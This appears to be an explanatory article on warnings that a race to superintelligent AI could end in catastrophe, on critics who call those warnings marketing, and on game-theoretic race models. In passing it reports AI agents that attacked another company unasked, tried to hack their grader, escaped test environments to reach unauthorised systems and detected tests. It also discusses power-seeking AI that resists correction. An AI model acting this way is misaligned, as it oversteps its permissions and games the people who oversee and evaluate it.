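# Warnings that a race to superintelligent AI could end in catastrophe, and the charge that they are marketing

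## What are the warnings about an AI race, and why do some people call them marketing?

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that equals people at most mental work, and then AI that surpasses them. Many researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, warn that the competition could end in catastrophe, meaning mass death or a worldwide breakdown, perhaps even human extinction. Critics answer that such warnings work as advertising, because a technology that might end the world sounds worth buying and funding. The argument became public in 2023, and in September 2026 it drew in the heads of four leading AI companies and the president of the United States.

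### Terms and contestants

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive task, which is close to how the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in a 2014 book. Neither term has an agreed test, so people can disagree about how close the same model is to either. *Frontier AI companies*, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are those that build the most capable models.

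*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want rather than writing out its aims, so it may learn something a little different from what they meant. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had asked them to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents also tried to hack the grader that scored their performance, and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears what a more capable swarm that behaved the same way could do. The extreme form of that fear is *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

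*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its more capable successors. It leaves less time for alignment because each model helps produce the next one sooner, while the people who check the models may not get any faster. Amodei thinks it is the main reason AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI are chief rivals, and both also want to outpace Chinese developers, a race that the Trump administration has been keen to win, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI compete as well. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that every company and every country faces intense competitive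 pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, which nobody yet has, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

### The race claim

In an *unfettered race*, developers compete to build AGI or superintelligence first, with no binding rule or agreement that limits speed or requires safety. People who warn about such a race argue that it pushes developers to make their systems more capable faster than they learn to align and control them, which makes a catastrophe more likely than it would be at a slower, coordinated pace.

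The claim that a race makes catastrophe more likely compares two ways of building superintelligent AI. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one percent with coordination and three percent without it would accept the claim and still expect things to go well.

The claim that a race is dangerous differs from the darker view that superintelligence is dangerous at any speed, though people often confuse the two. On the darker view, even a careful developer with no rivals and thirty years to work could lose control of what it built, so ending the race would allow more time but not necessarily make superintelligence safe. Accepting the race claim also doesn't require wanting all AI development to stop, as people sometimes assume. Amodei accepts it, writing that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks more acute, and the company he runs still trains models.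 He wants *pacing*, which means limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up, and writes that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

This confusion spoils much of the public argument. Pointing out that AI may cure diseases is a reasonable reply to someone who wants to stop all AI development, but it barely addresses the complaint that rivals are cutting corners.

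### The marketing charge

The marketing charge is that catastrophic warnings promote AI companies, whether or not the speakers intend it. It takes four forms, and critics tend to make several at once. The first is that warnings sell the product, since a system powerful enough to threaten humanity can presumably do ordinary business tasks. The second is that they attract investors, who will pay more for a stake in such a powerful technology; MPR News noted in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to offer shares to the public. The third is that they distract from present harms, such as biased algorithms and exploited labour, by focusing attention on a future that may never come. The fourth is that they shape regulation, because officials seek advice from people who seem to understand the danger, and those people can recommend rules that large companies can afford to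 follow but small rivals can't. When an industry shapes rules to serve itself, it is called *regulatory capture*.

Because the charge covers honest speakers as well as cynical ones, it is easy to confuse three questions: whether a warning benefits the speaker, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it is true. A firm that sells flood insurance gains when its customers fear floods, but its managers may fear floods as much as anyone, and neither their fear nor their profits affect whether a flood comes. Similarly, proof that a warning raised an AI company's valuation would show that the company benefited, but not whether the speaker believed the warning or whether it was true. Judging sincerity requires looking at what people say in private and what they give up, while judging truth requires looking at how AI systems behave and how competing developers treat safety.

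### Three public statements, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the laboratories did not pause.

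Amodei still thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because he did not see what anybody would do with the extra months. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive to any significant degree, so using the time to study their alignment felt to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

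On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence, 22-word warning. Its signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed initially, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The warning does not mention a race, or stopping or slowing AI development.

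Critics almost immediately called the statement marketing. In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker argued that talk of hypothetical extinction distracts the public and regulators from the concrete harms of AI today. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" so that the crowd will think they could win the fight. He called it bluffing, and thought that hype was hiding the technology's real problems while companies tried to gain more control over the industry.

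Baker and Rushkoff agree about who benefits but seem to disagree about the signatories' sincerity. Baker's word "disguised" suggests that the signatories knew what they were doing, whereas Rushkoff told PopSci in an email, "They mean well. Most of them." Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, said that many people in the field privately held such fears and that the statement was a "coming out" for some of them. He replied to the complaint about distraction that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

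In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. This would go much further than a six-month pause, but companies could still build any AI below superintelligence.

### 8 to 14 September 2026

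In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic unsettled the industry by announcing, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

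*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible. He also said that the people building AI sincerely believe it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His posts reached an audience of more than 100 million overnight. On the same Tuesday, OpenAI told reporters at a briefing about a mathematical result that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

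Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan points out that this time people still employed at Anthropic publicly backed the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, confirmed that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

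Researchers at OpenAI also endorsed the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). So did Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Coxon had left Anthropic before his equity vested. This is good evidence of what some insiders believe, but weaker evidence of the danger itself, since Hubinger presented his figure as a personal judgement.

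The first prominent dismissal came on Thursday 10 September from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. At a defence industry conference, he described a "doom loop" in which fears of mass unemployment, data centres and change in general had "coalesced in one well-written tweet", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). He did not deny that AI could do harm, but he thought the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with government could limit it. Michael had helped to lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its models, after which the Pentagon declared the firm a threat to its supply chain. By Friday President Trump had joined him, saying he had no concerns about extinction by AI, according to Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global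 rules* (2026).

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. He said the onset of recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face had changed his mind about speed. He proposed slowing down by placing outside evaluators in each company, setting joint limits among companies in democracies, and eventually reaching a global arrangement. He also acknowledged the marketing charge, saying that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

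Amodei's competitors quickly agreed with him. Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated his belief that AGI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees the company was considering slowing its development. In public, Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and he asked for the government's help with international coordination. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was slightly more reserved, writing on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

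*Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that on Sunday Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen. On Monday 14 September, as share prices slipped, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He posted that the one guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also reports that he asked the executives when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This is nearly the opposite of the marketing charge, because Trump thought the executives were asking for their own ruin, while Baker thought the warnings served the people who gave them.

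Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with the president that Monday, in a telephone call during a podcast interview, that there was too much alarm about AI. Huang also has an interest here, since a slower build-out of AI could reduce demand for advanced chips.

Three days later Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, took a position that fits neither camp. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he answered the passage about a commercial race to the bottom with "Yes, absolutely". He then observed that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he objected to leaving the AI industry to police itself.

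## What catastrophes could a race lead to, and by what steps?

People who think an unfettered race could end in catastrophe usually reason in four steps.

1. Developers, or the governments behind them, believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will win an enormous prize.
2. To get there first, they give safety less time and labour than they would if they had no rivals.
3. As a result, they deploy AI systems that they do not yet understand.
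4. One of those systems, or the struggle to own it, does harm that nobody can reverse.

The claims about the prize and the neglect of safety are about competition. They could be true of a race to build an airliner, and can be tested by watching how companies and governments behave. The claim about irreversible harm is mostly about AI, and someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible will doubt it however recklessly the companies behave. The claim about deploying poorly understood systems is about both competition and AI. A hurried aircraft maker may skip a test, but its engineers know which tests to run, whereas nobody has a reliable way to find out what goals an AI model has.

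If two governments believe that the first superintelligence will decide who rules the world, they will take the same safety shortcuts whether or not they are right.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that faster development is less safe. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. At every level of capability, they will therefore know less about safety than they would have at the slower pace. Competition also draws staff, and AI agents that can do research, away from safety and towards capabilities.

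Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that such models may soon do alignment research themselves, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Amodei had a similar reason in 2023 for thinking a pause would be useless. The argument is a fair one for building advanced models, but not for replacing them quickly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI development is safe as long as the most capable system a developer has built stays below the level the developer can handle. Testing can show that a developer is about to exceed that level, but this helps little if stopping would put the developer too far behind its rivals. A race therefore makes much of safety research less useful, even when the research is good.

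*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophes that affect about a tenth of humanity, from which the world could eventually recover, from *existential* catastrophes, which are irreversible. Irreversible harm is especially worrying because engineers have made most technologies safer by learning from accidents, and nobody would get to learn from one that killed everyone or permanently took control away from people.

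### Being overtaken, starting a war, losing control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a country that races. It could lose, it could start a war, or everybody could lose control of what the winner built. Arms races have always carried the risks of defeat and war, but the risk of losing control is new.

At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. An American sprint might therefore provoke China into a race that the United States could then lose.

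A race could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A government that fears losing its weapons might let AI decide when to launch them. As a precedent, the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each conclude that they would win.

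The most serious fear concerns nuclear deterrence, which works because a country that suffers a nuclear attack can still hit back. If AI let the attacker find every submarine and mobile launcher, the country could lose that ability. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such a search even if a superintelligence conducted it. But a government that feared its weapons could be found might still be quick to launch them.

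Rendall and colleagues don't think such a war is inevitable. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to fight over it, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres to stop something that looks harmless. They think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly going through an *intelligence explosion*, meaning rapid recursive self-improvement in which each new system builds a better one. Taiwan adds to the tension because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

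Loss of control starts in training, because developers can't see why a model does what they reward. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training but may lead to very different behaviour outside it. Nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system with the wrong aim could be expected to gather resources, resist correction and hide what it was doing. It could harm people without hating them; Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants on land that somebody wants to flood for a hydroelectric project.

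Even without haste, competition between states adds to the danger of power-seeking AI. States want AI that will help them prevail over powerful rivals, and a system built to do that has already learned a good deal about seeking power. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though this included systems well short of superintelligence.

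A war over AI could happen even if the AI worked perfectly, or if superintelligence were impossible but governments believed it could be built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list three other ways a catastrophe could happen even if AI were aligned. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power. A series of rapid disruptions could weaken societies until they collapsed. Or people could hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a sensible competitive reason, until they no longer controlled much.

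### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in a June 2024 essay series. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage and thought China was still a serious contender. "In the race to AGI, the free world's very survival will be at stake", he wrote, in a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

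The Trump administration has taken a similar position. Its 2025 AI Action Plan says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", and the president has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Amodei also took this side in October 2024, when he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI "to achieve robust military superiority".

The strongest argument for racing is that if one side holds back, somebody worse may take the lead. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, an authoritarian state might own the first superintelligence and could use it to make its rule permanent, at home and perhaps everywhere. Americans would have given up their influence over the technology without making it safer.

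Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could improve safety, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country two years ahead could spend one of those years on alignment and still finish first, but a country level with its rival would fall behind if it spent even a month that way.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing but gives an example of how reasonable it can look. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. Suppose it also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and that this would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. With the same figures, it would hold back if it thought extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance and trusted China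 to keep control of its AI.

Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on several things going right. Rendall and colleagues point out that China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States developed superintelligence, and then either accept American safety rules or lose its government without intolerable harm. Washington would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

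### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, their opponents' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that racing is more dangerous if these assumptions are true.

The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. AI would also have to prevent a nuclear power from retaliating, since otherwise that power could still deter an attack.

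A country that is behind knows it will have no defence once its rival finishes, so if it is going to act, it has to act early. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories, perhaps by hacking or with conventional weapons, might look less risky than waiting. Secrecy probably wouldn't prevent this, because other governments can observe the buildings and electricity that a project of that size needs. Good security protects the lead by stopping spies from stealing the model, but it also leaves the trailing country with one fewer alternative to force.

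The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous, because a system that can overpower any army can also overpower the army of the country that built it. They also make losing control more likely. The sudden leap that makes the advantage decisive leaves hardly any time to develop new safety methods, and the old ones may not work on a far more capable system. Even if the system stayed under control, a project meant to defend democracy would give the few people who controlled the system the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies.

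The argument is conditional, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. It doesn't apply to somebody who expects AI to strengthen countries gradually, as electricity did. But that person also lacks the main reason to race, because a country could recover from coming second.

Both sides' nuclear weapons make a pre-emptive attack frightening to launch, but fear of losing its own weapons could also lead a state to attack. Without that second effect, I would consider the prediction of a pre-emptive attack the weaker half of the argument.

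### A decision matrix

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice between racing and holding back as a game between two countries. The case for racing, as they reconstruct it, rests on four assumptions: that somebody can build AGI soon, that controlling it first lets a country dominate the others, that a country's security depends on who gains that position, and that a rival is racing or probably will. They then score each outcome, using the scores only to rank the outcomes, and revise the scores as their argument proceeds.

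| Outcome for one country | Case for racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting that the winner can dominate | After counting gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in the case for racing make the race a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both countries race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

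Counting the dangers lowers the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, but it doesn't change what either country should do, because 1 is still better than 0. Two governments could therefore agree that a race was terrible and run it anyway. The incentive changes only if, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, a lone racer might not come to dominate, since rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and cooperation brings benefits of its own. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, so each country needs good reason to trust the other.

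So the matrix doesn't refute the strongest argument for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They doubt any country could be certain of that. In July 2025 they thought no true race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between countries. They also leave out the possibility that extinction is much worse than domination by a rival. Including it could push the score for a mutual race below 0. Holding back would then be the better choice even against a racer, provided that a second racer added a good deal to the danger.

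### Do language models have goals?

All this assumes that AI could become dangerous in the ways described, which many people deny. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that a language model can't pursue anything, because it is a fixed function that runs when somebody uses it, has no inner life, and has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Researchers may find it useful to describe a model as wanting something, but in his view they are describing a regularity in its output, and a description can't cause anything. He thinks Bostrom's argument mistakes the described goal for a real one, which then somehow produces further goals such as self-preservation. He also regards this mistake as good publicity for the industry, though he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere.

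Loss of control doesn't require an inner life, though he is right that calling something a goal doesn't show that a model will behave like a person who has that goal. Rendall and colleagues point out that developers train AI to carry out increasingly complex strategies, and a strategy can succeed whether or not anything is conscious of it. The comparison with a thermostat also fails because an AI agent that meets an obstacle often looks for another route, whereas a thermostat with a cut wire does nothing. An agent is also more than a fixed function. Software runs the model repeatedly and feeds back the results of its earlier actions, so a plan can last for hours even though each run is brief.

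The attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked for, is a good test of Seymour's view. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident by OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward. Even if one doesn't call the break-in a goal, it was a step towards something else, and it had effects.

It is much less clear that more capable agents would develop lasting aims, such as staying switched on. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Testing may not settle this soon, because frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

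The disagreement doesn't follow party lines. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) complains that scepticism about AI has warped the judgement of many on the left, and says current methods are on track for AGI "with all the associated risks".

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more practical doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. In slides of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from making products and spreading them through society, and he sees a big gap between a capable model and a useful product.

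*AI as Normal Technology* also distinguishes capability from power. It argues that people became powerful more by using tools than by being clever, so a very intelligent system would not automatically be powerful. People could limit its power in many ways besides alignment, and the paper lists auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and the rule of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires. A review in the law journal Jotwell explains that, on this view, preparing now for superintelligence would probably mean preparing for the wrong thing.

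In February 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and others proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An unreliable agent would struggle to carry out a long plan against its developers, but a company that deploys it in a hurry can expect more accidents.

The best reply is that some of the danger arises before AI spreads through society. An AI company can use a new model the day it finishes training it, including to build the next one, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Least privilege also works only if it is enforced, and OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them. The other controls take time and money, and a company short of both will try to save them. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that people can control AI by ordinary means, but that makes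 it more important that companies don't skip those means under competitive pressure.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the systems Narayanan and Kapoor foresee would be so close to AGI that "normal" is the wrong word. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be true, but like the charge that warnings are marketing, it is about people's motives and is no better as evidence about AI.

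### Will AI improve itself explosively?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people. Rendall and colleagues rank the paper among the strongest arguments against such an intelligence explosion. Much of the doubt concerns diminishing returns. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, better AI researchers may only keep progress steady. Even a brilliant idea for a chip can't be put to use until someone builds the factory to make it.

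Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson have written a reply, and events in 2026 give their side some support. Rendall and colleagues think that early stages of the feedback loop may already be visible, because AI agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. Amodei goes further and credits recursive self-improvement with the recent acceleration. Neither observation shows that the loop will become explosive, because returns could still diminish.

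If Thorstad is right, people would have more time to notice and correct problems, and a sudden loss of control would be less likely. But the case for racing would weaken at least as much, because Katzke and Futerman argue that only a rapid leap would let one country pull decisively ahead. A government can't consistently dismiss the intelligence explosion as a safety concern and also cite it as the reason coming second would be fatal.

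### Could AI actually kill everyone?

Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, argued in 2023 that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reason from biology that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that greater intelligence does not decide the outcome. In the Late Devonian, plants spread so quickly that they changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

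They add that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories. Robotics is developing much more slowly than software, and each step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene. They also compare the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, and they think this kind of reasoning is a bad way to set priorities.

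AI's dependence on people is probably the best reason to think that extinction is not imminent. It protects people less well against loss of control, because a system that needs human help might obtain it by persuasion, payment or threats. On persuasion, Rendall and colleagues cite *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others. A catastrophe short of extinction wouldn't require AI to survive without people. The example of the Devonian plants, which had no goals, also weighs against the view that only a malicious AI could be dangerous.

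Checkpoints help only if somebody stops at them. A country that believed its rival was about to automate its chip factories would find it hard to stop partway through automating its own. Safety testing has the same problem in Carlsmith's model. Pascal's wager is a good objection to people who multiply a tiny probability by an infinite loss, but Hubinger's estimate was above 10 percent within a decade. Richards and colleagues would presumably think that figure far too high, but if it is even roughly right, precautions can be justified without assuming an infinite loss.

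The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the race even though he doesn't believe in superintelligence. In his post *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he wants outside intervention because he thinks the leading companies are too committed to their vision to reform themselves. He doesn't want to abandon AI research or let China take the lead, and he thinks AI could keep advancing with much less harm if these companies went about it differently.

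## Why would developers who fear catastrophe race anyway?

A sceptic who thinks the warnings are marketing can argue that the heads of AI companies would stop if they really believed their work might kill everyone. Most haven't stopped, so perhaps they don't believe it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, describes the usual reply, which is that somebody else will build the technology if they don't, and that this would be worse.

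Hassabis and Amodei gave a milder version of that reply at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he said, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so difficult.

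Executives might say such things without meaning them. Game theorists can't tell whether they are sincere, but they can check whether the reply makes sense by working out what a careful reasoner who fears catastrophe would do while rivals are also building.

The central idea is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. When everyone at a concert stands, nobody sees better than if all had stayed seated, but anyone who sits down alone can't see. Everyone standing is an equilibrium, even if the whole audience would rather sit.

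### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential early model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

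The number µ represents how much capability matters in deciding who wins. If µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety seldom changes the winner. If µ is small, a team that skimps on safety can easily beat a more capable team that is careful.

Each team in the model values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. So every team fears disaster and considers no outcome worse. The teams also know exactly how much danger they are creating, which no real developer knows.

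Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the truth, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team is in the same position, so in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, we can consider a team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

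- The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, because its AI works with probability *s*, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the expected benefit of the cut is ε × *se*/µ.
- The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*.

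The team keeps cutting precautions as long as it gains more than it loses. It stops when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

A crowded race is more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. A disaster caused by a rival would hurt the team just as much, but the team's own precautions do nothing to prevent that.

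When µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams would each choose *s* = 1/2, and the risk of disaster would be 1/2. With five teams, *s* would be 1/5 and the risk 4/5. All the teams would do better if they all took every precaution, because each would win as often as before and the winner's AI would be safe. But any one team could then gain by taking slightly less precaution.

Now suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team always wins, but its lead over the runner-up limits how careful it can be. If the leader chooses safety *s* and is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore lets the leader win only if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. At an enmity (*e*) of 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 is limited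 to a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 percent risk of disaster. The lead averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the average risk of disaster at that enmity is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows every capability |
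|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely if neither knows its own or the other's capability. If they know both, the leader still skimps on safety whenever its lead is under 0.5, which happens in three races out of four, and the average risk is about 0.42. Teams that don't know how close the race is can only respond to the average race, which isn't close enough to justify the risk when two teams are moderately hostile. Teams that do know can take risks in just the close races, where the risk is worth taking. When each team knows only its own capability, a team that finds it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and sometimes all the teams are weak.

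Armstrong and colleagues conclude that rivals should build trust, share technology or merge. They also treat the race as a one-time choice and assume that the first AI will be powerful enough to transform the world. A company that expected its rivals to catch up within a few months would have less reason to gamble.

### When the size of the disaster cancels out

Tan (2025; current draft May 2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a terrible risk may not stop a race by itself, because a country that holds back will still suffer the catastrophe if its rival causes it.

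Tan considers two countries that could each deploy an AGI. The one that deploys first pays the cost of deployment and wins the prize if the AGI is aligned. If it isn't aligned, both countries suffer the same loss. Waiting saves the cost but doesn't protect against the loss, so the loss doesn't affect a country's choice between deploying and waiting.

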